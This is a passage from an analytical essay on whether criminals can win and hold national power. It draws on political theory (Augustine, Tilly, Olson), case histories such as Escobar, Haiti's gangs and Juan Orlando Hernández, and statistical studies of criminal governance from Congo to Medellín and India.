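Olson remarked that men who win territory by violence take grand titles rather than call themselves bandits, and that historians later credit them with lofty motives. If so, criminals may seem absent from the list of rulers only because people stop calling them criminals once they win.

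In the fifth century, Augustine compared unjust kingdoms to robber bands in a chapter of *The City of God* titled *How Like Kingdoms Without Justice are to Robberies*. He wrote that a robber band has a leader, an agreement among its members and a rule for dividing the loot. If it grows until it captures cities and subdues peoples, it is called a kingdom, "not by the removal of covetousness, but by the addition of impunity". He also told of a pirate who said to Alexander the Great that they both seized what they could, but the pirate was called a robber because he had a small ship, while Alexander was called an emperor because he had a great fleet.

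In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist and historian Charles Tilly (1985) compared European states to protection rackets. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it. Governments that provoke or invent foreign threats and tax their subjects for defence do much the same. State violence and banditry also overlapped in practice for centuries. Kings hired bandits and licensed private ships to raid their enemies, and discharged soldiers often went back to robbery. Tilly presented the comparison as an analogy and conceded that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name".

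Tilly also adopted the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's definition of legitimacy, which gives ordinary people little part in it. Under this definition, an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities are likely to back its decisions. Tilly added that they are more likely to back one that controls substantial force, because they fear retaliation and want stability. On this view, rulers can gain legitimacy by winning, so legitimacy cannot explain who wins.

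Conquerors can win countries by illegitimate means. A conqueror who broke the law in force before his victory did so, whatever historians later called him. By the same test, a drug trafficker who captured a capital and declared himself president would count as a criminal who had won a country, but there seems to be no modern case of this. The renaming of victors therefore does little to explain the record of modern drug lords.

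Even if legitimacy comes only after victory, the winner has to hold the country until then. Conquest may take few soldiers if the old army collapses, but holding the country afterward takes many enforcers. Suppose a conqueror of ten million people starts with no willing subjects and wins over a tenth of the population each year. With the ratios used above, he needs 200,000 enforcers in the first year and 128,000 in the fifth. Over those five years, the minimum period for lasting national power, he needs an average of 164,000, about eight times what an accepted ruler would need.

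Tilly wrote that a king's soldiers could not by themselves keep control of anything larger than a small city-state. Kings relied on local lords who had their own armed men and might use them against the king. To secure the lords' cooperation, kings gave them offices and tax exemptions while gradually disarming them. In France, Cardinal Richelieu was declaring a royal monopoly of force by the late 1620s, but it took about another fifty years to become effective. Popular resistance also forced rulers to accept limits on their power.

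Would-be kings in that period often faced rivals like themselves, whereas a trafficker today usually faces a government that already has an army. By Stinchcombe's definition, an unpopular president can still be legitimate if courts and foreign governments honour his signature. A trafficker would have to win their support away from the president. This may help explain why criminals are more powerful where the state is weak.

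### Rulers whom most people hate

The governed have more force than their rulers, as Hume said, but a ruler may need little legitimacy among ordinary people if they cannot combine that force. Suppose that overthrowing a tyrant would be worth $1,000 to each of ten million subjects, or $10 billion in total. If one more protester raises the chance of success by one in a million, his own expected gain is a tenth of a cent, and he risks prison. Olson used such reasoning to explain why resolute autocrats, from the first pharaohs to Saddam Hussein, could survive while causing terrible suffering.

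Adam Przeworski argued in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* that an authoritarian regime can survive losing its legitimacy, and that liberalisation requires an open break within the ruling group. Selectorate theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, also focuses on the small coalition whose support a leader needs to stay in office. A dictator with $100 million to give away can offer $100,000 each to a thousand generals and officials, or $10 to each of ten million subjects. If he needs only the thousand, he will pay them and can neglect everyone else. The thousand have reason to stay loyal because a new leader might leave them out of his coalition.

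This seriously challenges any theory in which most subjects must believe in their ruler. It is less of a challenge to Hume, whose example was the loyalty of the soldiers. Each of the thousand also has to guess what the others will do. An official who deserts alone will probably go to prison, while one who stays until everyone else has left may share the dictator's fate. Przeworski therefore thought that any sign of approaching conflict could threaten a ruling group's unity.

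A visible loss of legitimacy can be a signal that splits a regime. *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* lists mass unrest and mass non-compliance among such signals, along with an economic crisis and strong foreign pressure. Public hatred may therefore have little effect for years, then a large one once people can see how widely others share it. This makes it hard to test whether lost legitimacy brings regimes down. Levi cites the economist Timur Kuran's finding that a regime's perceived legitimacy becomes apparent only while people are overthrowing it. Attributing every collapse to lost legitimacy, and every survival to legitimacy that nobody could observe, explains nothing. A useful test would need evidence of what people believed before the crisis, such as tax evasion, draft refusal or desertion.

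The coordination argument also implies that legal office is valuable even if nobody respects the person who holds it. When a president gives an order, each officer knows that the others have heard it from the person they are used to obeying. A trafficker who pays the officers more still has to secretly convince each one that the rest will follow him. He may therefore get further by running for office, or by bribing whoever holds it, than by attacking the capital.

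## Case histories of criminals who reached for national power

Criminals have sought national power in several ways. Pablo Escobar ran for Congress in Colombia, Bolivian traffickers backed a coup, and traffickers in Honduras paid a politician who became president. In Haiti, gangs hold much of the capital by force.

The seven cases below all peaked in 1980 or later. In each, a person or group that a court, a government or the UN has linked to serious crime gained a national office or control of part of a country. Other cases would also qualify. These seven are well known and vary in how they began and ended, which makes them useful for comparing explanations, but they cannot show how often such attempts succeed.

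A case can show whether criminal money can buy national power only if the money came first. A general who seizes power and later takes drug money shows what an army can do. Escobar and the Haitian gangs started with criminal income. Luis García Meza of Bolivia, Manuel Noriega of Panama, Dési Bouterse of Suriname and Juan Orlando Hernández of Honduras started with a military post or a seat in Congress. Ahmed al-Sharaa of Syria started with an armed movement that had a political cause.

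### Criminal wealth first

Escobar was already rich from cocaine when he entered politics. He had paid for football pitches and several hundred houses in poor parts of Medellín, where many people saw him as a benefactor. He and a local politician, Jairo Ortega, tried to join New Liberalism, a reformist offshoot of the Liberal Party, but its leader, Luis Carlos Galán, threw them out. Another Liberal faction accepted them. In March 1982 Ortega won one of the 199 seats in the Chamber of Representatives. Escobar became his alternate and sat when Ortega was absent. Even this minor post gave Escobar immunity from arrest, which was valuable because Colombia had signed an extradition treaty with the United States in 1979.

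In August 1983 Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, an ally of Galán who had just become justice minister, denounced drug money in politics. The newspaper *El Espectador* reprinted its report of Escobar's 1976 arrest for cocaine smuggling. Congress lifted Escobar's immunity that October, fifteen months after he took his seat. Escobar could outspend everyone who drove him out, but he couldn't make a respectable party keep him or stop a newspaper from reporting his arrest again.

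Gunmen working for the traffickers killed Lara in April 1984. President Belisario Betancur, who had opposed extradition, then began to approve it, and Escobar fought the policy for seven years with bombs, kidnappings and murders. In August 1989 gunmen killed Galán, the favourite to become the next president. César Gaviria, who was no friendlier to the traffickers, took over his candidacy. That November a bomb destroyed an airliner that Gaviria had been expected to take, killing all 107 people on board. Gaviria was not on the flight, and he won the presidency in 1990.

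Pablo Escobar forced Colombia's government to stop extraditing Colombians, but he never controlled its army or its tax office. President Gaviria's government offered traffickers who surrendered shorter sentences and protection from extradition, and in June 1991 the assembly writing a new constitution voted to ban the extradition of Colombians. Escobar surrendered the same day and moved into a comfortable prison that he had helped to design. He escaped in July 1992, when the government tried to move him. Police, by then helped by the United States and by his criminal rivals, killed him in December 1993.

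Escobar's recklessness is an obvious explanation for his failure, and it would count as a human limit. The leaders of the rival Cali cartel, who preferred bribery to bombings, provide a partial test of this explanation. About $6 million of their money went into Ernesto Samper's winning presidential campaign in 1994, although Samper denied knowing about it. In 1995, under heavy American pressure, Samper's police arrested the two brothers who led the cartel. Greater patience had brought them closer to the presidency than Escobar ever came, but they still depended on a president whom the United States could pressure more than they could.

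Haiti's gangs have come closer to national power by using force. Politicians and businesspeople armed and paid many of them for years, until kidnapping and extortion gave them an income of their own. According to UN Geneva (2026), extortion is now a core source of revenue, alongside drug and weapons trafficking. The main coalition, Viv Ansanm, united gangs that had long fought one another. Its best-known leader is Jimmy Chérizier, a former policeman.

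In early 2024 Haiti's gangs attacked together, freed thousands of prisoners and closed the capital's airport while the prime minister, Ariel Henry, was abroad. Henry agreed to resign under this pressure, but the gangs could not install a successor. Haitian politicians and Caribbean governments negotiated a transitional council that gave the gangs no seat. The council's mandate was due to end on 7 February 2026, according to a United Nations report (2026). The Rio Times' *Haiti Forces Say They Seized Gang Block* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé was heading the government at the end of November 2026.

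On 17 November 2026 the UN human rights office said that armed groups "continue to control large areas" of Port-au-Prince and beyond, as quoted in The Rio Times' *Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026* (2026). Gangs have held Martissant, a district on the main road south, since 2021, charging tolls or firing on traffic. According to a 2023 UN report cited in The Rio Times' *Haiti Launches Offensive to Retake Key Road* (2026), gangs demanded about $380 from people crossing the stretch of the capital they held. Despite holding this territory, the gangs have never controlled the national government.

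A shortage of men does not explain this. ABC Color's *Cinco fuerzas nacionales y extranjeras enfrentan a las bandas armadas en Haití* (2026) cites an estimate by the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, that Viv Ansanm has 12,000 to 20,000 members, 3,000 of them heavily armed. Haiti has about 13,000 police and 1,400 soldiers. In March, Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland (2026) reported a UN finding that one in four Haitians, or about 3 million people, lived under gang control. If Viv Ansanm controlled all of those areas, it would have one member for every 150 to 250 residents, and it would need about 48,000 to 80,000 members to match that ratio across the whole country. The Jalisco cartel, by the estimate given earlier, has one member for every 4,200 Mexicans.

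The government has been able to call on outside forces in a way the gangs cannot. The UN Security Council authorised a Gang Suppression Force of 5,500, of whom 2,181 had arrived by October. El Salvador sent more than 2,000 soldiers of its own after gangs ambushed four of its servicemen that month, and a private American firm, Vectus Global, supplied another task force. The government is weak, but unlike the gangs it has legitimacy in Stinchcombe's sense, meaning that other authorities back it.

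Many Haitians also oppose the gangs. Thousands marched in support of the Salvadoran troops on 17 November. In late 2025, self-defence groups helped the security forces stop the gangs from expanding in the capital, according to the *Quarterly Report on the human rights situation in Haiti* (2026) by BINUH, the UN's political mission there. The coalition is also divided, and several of its member gangs fought one another in 2026.

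Pro-government forces took back some ground in November. Salvadoran troops recovered the national electricity company's headquarters, a police post and a football stadium, according to Diario Libre's *Fuerza de Supresión de Pandillas anuncia que operaciones en Haití entran en* (2026). On 30 November Fils-Aimé announced that forces had seized a block in the stronghold of a gang leader known as Ti Lapli. Nobody had independently confirmed this, and most reports of progress came from the forces themselves. The campaign may weaken public support, since at least 514 people died in security operations from July to September.

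### Office first

General Luis García Meza commanded Bolivia's army when Hernán Siles Zuazo, a left-wing former president, came first in the election of June 1980. García Meza seized power on 17 July, before Siles could take office. The army had its own reasons to act, including a congressional inquiry into crimes under an earlier military ruler. Argentina's junta helped with the coup, and cocaine traffickers reportedly helped to pay for it. People soon called it the Cocaine Coup. Colonel Luis Arce Gómez, the new interior minister, was a cousin of the trafficker Roberto Suárez, who reputedly made $400 million a year at his peak.

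The coup brought the traffickers official protection and made García Meza president. He banned political parties and jailed or exiled opponents. But the United States withheld recognition and cut off aid. In February 1981 he tried to placate Washington by dismissing Arce Gómez, but failed. Rival officers rebelled several times and forced him to resign on 4 August 1981, after just over a year in power. The army stayed in power under two more generals until October 1982, when Siles took the office he had been about to assume before the coup. A Bolivian court later sentenced García Meza to thirty years in prison.

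García Meza had both an army and drug money, so the two together are not enough to keep a ruler in power. The money enriched his circle and gave officers outside it little reason to defend him. It is hard to say how much the drug connection contributed to his fall, because his government was also brutal and the economy was failing.

Manuel Noriega kept his officers' support long enough to rule Panama for over six years, though he never became president. He ran the country's military intelligence from 1970 and took command of its armed forces in August 1983. For years he took money from both Medellín traffickers and the CIA. When President Eric Arturo Delvalle tried to dismiss him in February 1988, the legislature removed Delvalle instead. Noriega also survived American indictments and sanctions, and an officers' revolt in October 1989. His rule ended that December, when the United States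 invaded with more than 20,000 troops. A jury in Miami later convicted him of drug trafficking.

Dési Bouterse was a convicted drug smuggler when he became Suriname's president, but he had gained his army command and political following before the conviction. He led a sergeants' coup in 1980 and remained in charge until an elected government took over in 1988. He also founded the party that later brought him back to power. In 1999 a Dutch court convicted him of cocaine smuggling in his absence, but Suriname did not extradite him because it does not hand over its citizens. Parliament elected him president in 2010, and he served two terms, until his party lost the 2020 election.

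In Honduras, criminal money came earlier in the rise to power. Juan Orlando Hernández entered Congress in 1998 for the National Party, one of two parties that had dominated the country's politics for most of the previous century. He became president of Congress in 2010 and president of the country in January 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Juan Orlando Hernandez, Former President Of Honduras, Sentenced To 45 Years* dates his part in a trafficking conspiracy to 2004 or earlier and describes how he used millions of dollars in bribes to advance his career.

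In return, heavily armed police guarded the traffickers' cocaine on its way through Honduras, and a former national police chief pleaded guilty to taking part in the conspiracy. Hernández supported the extradition of some traffickers who threatened his position, which won him credit abroad. He promised others that they would be safe if they paid him and followed his instructions. The conspirators moved more than 400 tons of cocaine towards the United States.

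Four hundred tons would be worth between $6 billion and $7 billion at the border price Kilmer and colleagues used, about $17,000 a kilogram. If the bribes to Hernández totalled $50 million, an invented figure that is probably too high, they would be less than 1 per cent of that. The traffickers in Honduras received lower prices because the drugs still had to reach the border, and they had other officials to pay. Even so, bribing the president was cheap, and traffickers who can buy protection at such a price have little reason to try to govern.

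Each office also helped Hernández reach or keep the next. The historian Frank stresses in a sharply critical opinion piece, *Trump's Favorite Drug Trafficker Returns Triumphantly to Honduras* (2026), that he led the removal of Supreme Court judges while president of Congress. Their replacements later struck down the constitution's ban on re-election. He won a second term in 2017 amid opposition claims of fraud, which Por Esto's *Juan Orlando Hernández queda libre en Honduras* (2026) also mentions.

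Juan Orlando Hernández left office in January 2022 after eight years, and the opposition's Xiomara Castro succeeded him. Honduras extradited him that April. A New York jury convicted him in March 2024, and the judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison. On 1 December 2025 President Donald Trump granted him a full pardon. Insider.gr's *Ονδούρα* reports that the pardon coincided with Trump's support for Nasry Asfura, who won the Honduran presidential election. In April 2026 an appeals court dismissed Hernández's appeal because of the pardon and annulled the trial court's judgment, according to La Prensa's *Audiencia de Juan Orlando Hernández continuará este miércoles en Honduras* (2026).

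Hernández flew home in July to face a separate case over $10.8 million of public money that he had allegedly diverted to his 2013 campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Honduras ex-President Hernandez to return home after Trump pardon* (2026). El Heraldo's *Juzgado dicta sobreseimiento definitivo a Juan Orlando Hernández en caso Pandora II* reports that a judge dismissed the case on 1 September because no money trail led to the campaign. Prosecutors could still appeal.

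A jury heard the evidence against Hernández and found him guilty. No American judgment against him now stands, but the pardon was not a ruling on that evidence. Hernández has always denied the charges, and several witnesses were traffickers who could hope for shorter sentences, the usual weakness of informant evidence.

### Armed force with a political cause

Ahmed al-Sharaa led al-Qaeda's branch in Syria during the civil war. The United States designated him a terrorist in 2013 and later offered $10 million for information about him. He broke with al-Qaeda in 2016. The group he led afterwards governed much of Idlib province for years, with its own ministries, courts and taxes. In December 2024 his forces led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad. The United States withdrew the reward within weeks, and in November 2025 the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on him shortly before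 he visited the White House.

Sharaa appointed a third of the parliament that first met in July 2026, and regional electoral colleges chose most of the rest. The Spokesman-Review's *New Syrian parliament meets for first time in Damascus* notes that the parliament's powers are limited and that Sweida province remained outside state control. Sharaa was still acting as president on 28 November 2026, when a new member took the oath before him (Ibrahim, 2026, *Before President al-Sharaa, People's Assembly member takes constitutional oath*).

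Sharaa took power by illegitimate means under the definition used here, because Syrian law forbade his rebellion. Foreign governments began to treat him as legitimate after he had won, as we would expect from Tilly's account. But many of his fighters had joined to overthrow Assad, a motive that a trafficker's gunmen lack, so we can learn little from his career about whether criminal money can buy the same loyalty.

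### Against the five-year threshold

| Case | What came first | Highest position | Time held | Five years of national control? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar | Cocaine fortune | Alternate member of Congress | 15 months | No | Congress lifted his immunity |
| Haiti's gangs | Extortion and kidnapping | Control of much of the capital | Over 5 years in one district | No | Continuing, under attack |
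| García Meza | Army command | President | About 1 year | No | Revolt by other officers |
| Noriega | Army career | Military ruler | Over 6 years | Yes | US invasion |
| Bouterse | Army post | Military ruler, then elected president | About 8 years, then 10 | Yes | Elections, both times |
| Hernández | Seat in Congress | President | 8 years | Yes | End of his second term |
| Sharaa | Armed movement | President | Nearly 2 years | Too early to know | Still in office |

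The three who lasted had an army, a party or an electorate that they either gained before they had criminal money or got from another source. Escobar had voters too, but he had won many of them with gifts paid for with cocaine money. The result would be the same with a threshold of three years or six. A one-year threshold would add García Meza and Sharaa, who both also had armed forces behind them.

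The pattern is still weak evidence. Six of the seven cases so far can be clearly judged against the threshold. Four of those six had an army or party, and three of the four lasted. If chance alone had decided which three of the six lasted, all three would have come from those four one time in five (4 of 20 combinations). That calculation treats the six as a random sample, which they are not.

The pattern is also close to a truism, because almost every national ruler, honest or criminal, has had an army or a party first. The cases would be evidence about crime in particular only if criminals had more trouble than other people acquiring an army or a party. Galán's expulsion of Escobar is direct evidence that they sometimes do, but Hernández kept his party's backing for years while, according to prosecutors, taking traffickers' money. There is no way to know whether he would have won the 2013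 election without that money.

American power may also explain how these careers ended. All the cases except Sharaa's are in Latin America or the Caribbean, within easy reach of the United States, which invaded Panama, refused to recognise García Meza and prosecuted Hernández. A criminal ruler in a country that mattered less to the United States might last longer. These cases also exclude any president whose drug backers were never exposed.

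### Looking for a counterexample

A convincing counterexample would be someone who used criminal income to gain control of a national government and held on for five years. Habibullah Kalakani meets part of this description. He was an army deserter and highway robber who captured Kabul in January 1929, while its defenders were busy with a tribal revolt against Afghanistan's king, and proclaimed himself emir. Conservative clerics who hated the king's reforms supported him. Nine months later Nadir Khan, a former general with wider support, took the city with tribal fighters and had Kalakani executed.

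In the seventeenth century, criminal wealth helped the Zheng family establish a lasting government in Taiwan. Zheng Zhilong made a fortune from smuggling and piracy off the Chinese coast, and in 1628 the Ming dynasty gave him a naval command because it could not defeat him. His son, known in Europe as Koxinga, used the family's ships and trade to drive the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662, and the family ruled there until 1683. Their rise took two generations and also depended on an official post and the cause of restoring the Ming. The Dutch force they defeated was a trading company's distant garrison.

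Charles Taylor was a fugitive before he became president of Liberia. The Liberian government, where he had worked, accused him of embezzling about $900,000, and in 1985 he escaped from an American jail while awaiting extradition. He invaded Liberia in December 1989 with a small force trained in Libya. Within a year he controlled most of the country outside the capital, and he paid for much of the war by selling timber, diamonds and other plunder. In 1997 he won the presidency with about 75 per cent of the vote, partly because many Liberians feared he would restart the war if he lost. He held office for six years, until rebels, a war-crimes indictment and American pressure forced him out.

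Taylor's army and his illicit income grew together, each helping the other. This makes him an exception to the strict form of the pattern, in which lasting power requires an army, party or electorate that criminal money did not build. But foreign governments helped him start, and the state he fought was already collapsing. His career suggests that plunder can pay for an army where the existing one has fallen apart. Escobar faced a government whose army, police and courts still worked, and his money bought him only an alternate's seat.

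## Statistical studies of criminal power over politics and territory

Researchers can compare criminal power most easily across villages and neighbourhoods, which are numerous and differ in wealth, policing and criminal control. For national politics, they mostly have to count politicians who face criminal cases, and these counts don't show how the politicians gained office.

### Mines and villages in eastern Congo

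If Olson was right about settled bandits, armed men should protect and tax a place when it produces something worth taxing. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested this in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas. His surveyors reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 on. They spent a week in each village training local experts to compile its history, and checked this against private interviews in randomly chosen households.

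The region's two main minerals are coltan, an ore used in electronics, and gold. A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day and porters carry it out by road, so an armed group can block the road and take a share. A gold miner finds at most about ten grams a day and can easily hide it. In 2000 manufacturers rushed to buy coltan before the launch of Sony's PlayStation 2, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006, when investors wanted a safe asset.

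Armed groups can affect the local price of a mineral, so Sánchez de la Sierra used American prices, which a Congolese militia could hardly influence. His model, in simplified form, is:

Y = place effect + year effect + a × (coltan site × log of coltan price) + b × (gold site × log of gold price) + error

Y records, for example, whether an armed group had a monopoly of violence at a site in a given year. The place effect removes lasting differences between sites, and the year effect removes anything that affected all sites at once, such as the outbreak of a war. The number a measures how much more often armed groups settled at coltan sites than elsewhere when coltan became more expensive.

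When the coltan price doubled, an index of taxation, protection and armed monopoly at the coltan mines rose by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread between observations). The effect came from mines near airstrips, where traders could fly the ore out. When the gold price rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings, and a doubling of the price raised the village index by 0.33 standard deviations. The groups also sold permits to work in the mines and taxed the food markets.

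Evidence from the same region supports Olson's argument about time horizons. In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues studied villages where an international military operation had permanently stopped bandits from collecting taxes. The bandits who had been taxing and protecting these villages began to plunder them violently.

Some groups resembled small states. In September 2017 a militia called the NDC-R had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It also taxed businesses 10 per cent of their turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the government's. It punished tax evasion, held a census and had its own anthem. The militia had about one member for every 16 adults it taxed. At that ratio, a group would need more than 600,000 members to run a country of ten million adults.

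National army soldiers acting for their own profit accounted for 26 per cent of the 615 episodes in which an armed group settled in a village. Households regarded the soldiers as legitimate in 69 per cent of their episodes, compared with 17 per cent for groups with foreign ethnic ties. Villagers did better, as measured by cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village, when soldiers or local militiamen settled there, but not when foreign-linked groups did.

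The main weakness is that villagers had to date events up to two decades old from memory. They may remember the armed men as arriving in the boom year because that year was memorable. The study is good evidence about when armed men settle, but only in places that the state had already largely withdrawn from.

### Landowners and the Sicilian Mafia

In the early 1890s, Sicilian peasants joined socialist leagues, the Fasci, to make demands of landowners, and the state was too weak to help either side much. According to *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020), landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to the Mafia to resist the peasants, which partly explains the Mafia's spread by 1900.

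Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether the peasant leagues strengthened the Mafia by using the severe drought of 1893, which affected where the leagues formed. Comparing towns with and without leagues would not show this, because peasants may have organised where the Mafia was already oppressing them. In an invented example, drought raises the share of towns with a league by 40 percentage points and the share with a strong Mafia by 20. If drought affects the Mafia only through the leagues, a league raises the chance of a strong Mafia by 20/40, or 50 percentage points.

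The method assumes that the drought of 1893 affected the Mafia's spread only through the peasant leagues. But hunger may also have increased theft, and landowners might have hired mafiosi against thieves even if no peasant had joined a league. *Weak States* reports that rainfall before and after the critical period had no effect on the Mafia's spread, so dry places were not simply more prone to it. That check cannot rule out an effect through theft. Either way, landowners would have been hiring protection that the state did not provide.

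The Mafia therefore gained some of its early influence by serving people who already had power. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the same researchers suggest that mafias in several countries partly filled a void left by a weak state and may then have helped keep the state weak.

### Criminal governance in Latin America

Criminal governance occurs when a criminal group sets and enforces rules for people who are not its members. Recent work on Latin America has found that a stronger state does not necessarily leave such groups less room to rule, contrary to the view that criminals rule mainly where the state is absent.

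*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2020 opinion survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 countries. Interviewers asked whether there were gangs or other criminal groups where the respondent lived and, if so, what those groups did. Fourteen per cent of respondents said the groups kept order or reduced crime, with national figures between 5 and 26 per cent. This corresponds to 77 to 101 million people, or 67 to 90 million after the researchers reweighted the samples to match census data.

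These people live with criminal governance, but gangs do not rule all of them. Someone whose local gang forbids robbery around its one drug corner counts the same as someone in a shantytown ruled by a heavily armed group. The survey also asked about "your municipality or neighborhood", so some respondents may have been thinking of a gang on the other side of the city.

Other flaws probably make the estimate too low. In Central America and the Dominican Republic, nobody reported more than one gang activity, apparently because respondents thought they could choose only one. A person who saw gangs both extort people and keep order may therefore have reported only the extortion. In Colombia, the 2020 survey found criminal governance in the neighbourhoods of 9 per cent of respondents, and a 2023 survey with clearer questions found it in the neighbourhoods of 15 per cent.

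Among respondents with a criminal group nearby, those whose local group governed had more confidence in the government and were less likely to think the police were corrupt. Governing groups were also more common in districts with more police stations and military bases per head. The second result is less certain because it sometimes lost statistical significance when Uribe and colleagues excluded Colombia and Venezuela, where rebels might be mistaken for criminals.

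Uribe and colleagues think the most convincing explanation for this correlation is that state presence leads gangs to govern, but there are other possible explanations. A growing local economy could attract both officials and gangs. Gangs that keep order could also make it easier for the state to open schools and clinics, though it is hard to see why gangs would govern if that brought more police stations.

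### Police and gang rule in Medellín

Better evidence for that explanation comes from Medellín, a city of 2.6 million people with more than 350 small gangs, known as combos. In most poor and middle-income neighbourhoods, a combo punishes theft, settles quarrels and charges residents for these services. *Gang Rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) tests how these gangs responded to the state, using a change the city had made for other reasons.

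In 1987 the city redrew its internal borders and organised policing and dispute resolution by the new districts. Some neighbouring blocks that had shared a headquarters now depended on different ones, with one block much closer to its headquarters than the other. Over the following decades the city nearly tripled its police per head, and the closer blocks were better placed to benefit. Blattman and colleagues compared such pairs using a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses.

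When a block became 400 metres closer to the state, the median change, its residents found the state about 12 per cent more accessible, and their reports of gang rule rose by 23 per cent. Those reports should have fallen if gangs merely filled gaps left by the state.

Gang leaders said they governed because an orderly neighbourhood gives the police less cause to enter and because grateful residents are less likely to inform on the gang. The second reason extends Reuter's point about informants from a dealer's employees to his neighbours. The increase in gang rule was concentrated near profitable drug markets, where gangs have the most to protect. But Blattman and colleagues found no sign that governing won the residents' loyalty. In the neighbourhoods with the most drug money, the gangs' legitimacy fell as their rule grew, perhaps because residents disliked the drug trade more than they valued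 the order.

The comparison assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at the new borders. Blattman and colleagues found no abrupt differences in the characteristics they checked, but the borders could have had other, unrecorded effects over three decades. The study also covers only one city. An earlier version of *Gang rule* describes an experiment in which Medellín intensified city services in selected neighbourhoods for two years. Gang rule did not decrease, which casts doubt on the idea that the state can easily displace gangs, but two years may be too short to tell.

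Criminals can govern more people where the state is strong and still have less power to defy it, so these results are consistent with the evidence from Congo and Sicily that weak states help criminals. The NDC-R could tax 108 villages openly because the government was largely absent. A combo in Medellín governs a few streets in a city whose police can enter when they choose, and it governs partly to give the police less reason to come.

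Gangs of this kind also depend on the state they evade. They profit from drugs because the law keeps legal competitors out of the market, and the state pays for the roads, hospitals and army. A gang that tried to replace the government would take on those costs and lose the quiet that its governing is meant to secure. Uribe and colleagues observe that the region's governing gangs do not try to overthrow the state or secede from it, and rarely challenge it militarily in a serious way.

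Many criminal groups do try to influence the state. LASA Forum's *Varieties of Criminal Governance in Latin American Democracies* describes groups that intimidate voters, buy votes and make alliances with politicians. Some infiltrate town governments, police forces and courts to obtain legal protection. They need a cooperative mayor or police chief for this, and the mayor's office is useful to them only while the state that gives it authority continues to work.

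### Indian politicians with criminal cases

India has unusually good data on criminal cases against politicians because candidates must declare them in sworn statements. The Association for Democratic Reforms (ADR 2024) found that 251 of the 543 members elected to the lower house of parliament in 2024, or 46 per cent, had such cases. The share was 23 per cent in 2004 and has risen at every election since. Of the 251, 170 faced serious charges such as murder or kidnapping.

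Only 27 of the new members, about 5 per cent of the house, had been convicted. Police can open cases over a protest, or because a rival has influence with them, so some of the increase in charges may reflect more accusations rather than more crime.

In *When Crime Pays* (2017), the political scientist Milan Vaishnav argued that many people who vote for candidates facing criminal charges know about them, and that these voters may want a politician with a reputation for toughness where the state enforces its rules badly and communities compete for its favours. Parties want candidates who can pay for their own campaigns.

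The results seem to fit this argument. The Mooknayak's *Shocking! ADR Report Shows Candidates with Criminal Cases in Lok Sabha 2024* reports that 15.3 per cent of candidates with criminal cases won in 2024, compared with 4.4 per cent of those without. But most candidates have no real chance, and the two groups may also differ in party.

Suppose 1,000 candidates stand for major parties, half of them face criminal cases, and 40 per cent win both among those with cases and among those without. Another 7,000 candidates stand for tiny parties or as independents. A tenth of these face cases, and 2 per cent of each group win. Overall, 214 of the 1,200 candidates with cases win, or 17.8 per cent, compared with 326 of the 6,800 without, or 4.8 per cent. This gap is much like the real one, although cases have no effect on winning in this example. The real gap alone therefore cannot show that voters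 prefer accused candidates, though it does suggest that cases rarely ruin a career.

The 251 members also do not govern India as a group. Together they are only 21 short of a majority, but they belong to rival parties, and apart from their open police cases, many may have nothing in common.

### Billionaires in office

Criminals rarely become national rulers, but this is informative only when compared with how often other rich people do. In *Billionaire Politicians*, Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2023) studied more than 2,000 people on the *Forbes* list and found that over 11 per cent had held or sought political office. Those who had tended to aim for influential positions.

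The share of billionaires who hold or seek political office varies widely by country. Good Authority, a political science website, gives 36.4 per cent for Chinese billionaires, 21.3 per cent for Russians and 3.7 per cent for Americans. If many of the Chinese cases are seats in the national legislature, which hardly ever rejects what the leadership proposes, the Chinese figure is a poor measure of billionaires' power. The data also leave out donations, media ownership and private contacts, as Krcmaric and colleagues acknowledge. An American billionaire who finances a president's campaign counts only if he also holds or seeks office.

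Oxfam calculated that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely than less wealthy people to hold office, according to Fortune (2026). The ratio is so large partly because only a tiny share of other people hold office. It also does not separate the effect of money from the effects of the ambition and connections that helped some billionaires get rich.

My guess is that twenty private criminals have ever been worth $1 billion. If they entered politics at the same rate as legal billionaires, about two of them would have held or sought office. Escobar did, so the record is not far from that estimate.

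Far fewer billionaires have led a country, among them Silvio Berlusconi, Sebastián Piñera and Donald Trump. If we guess that one billionaire in 200 does so, the chance that none of twenty criminal billionaires would is 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent. Even if criminal money were as useful in politics as legal money, we should probably expect no drug lord to have used it to become a country's leader. The absence of such cases is therefore much weaker evidence of a special barrier to criminals than it first appears. The barrier may come earlier, in the difficulty of becoming that rich through crime.

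### Officials and outside groups

Criminal influence can also come from inside the state. The *Global Organized Crime Index 2025* (2025), from the Geneva-based research organisation Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), compares 193 countries. It treats officials involved in crime, or "state-embedded actors", as an obstacle to reducing crime. Experts score the influence of several types of criminal actor in each country out of 10.

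State-embedded actors are the most prevalent type of criminal actor. GI-TOC rates their influence as severe (a score of at least 7.5) in 80 countries, or 41 per cent of the total. It gives foreign criminal groups an average score of 5.68, after the sharpest increase of any type since 2023, and mafia-style groups an average of about 4. Officials also ranked first in the original index, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In Europe, however, GI-TOC's *Global Organized Crime Index Continental Overview Europe* (2026) identifies foreign actors as the most concerning type.

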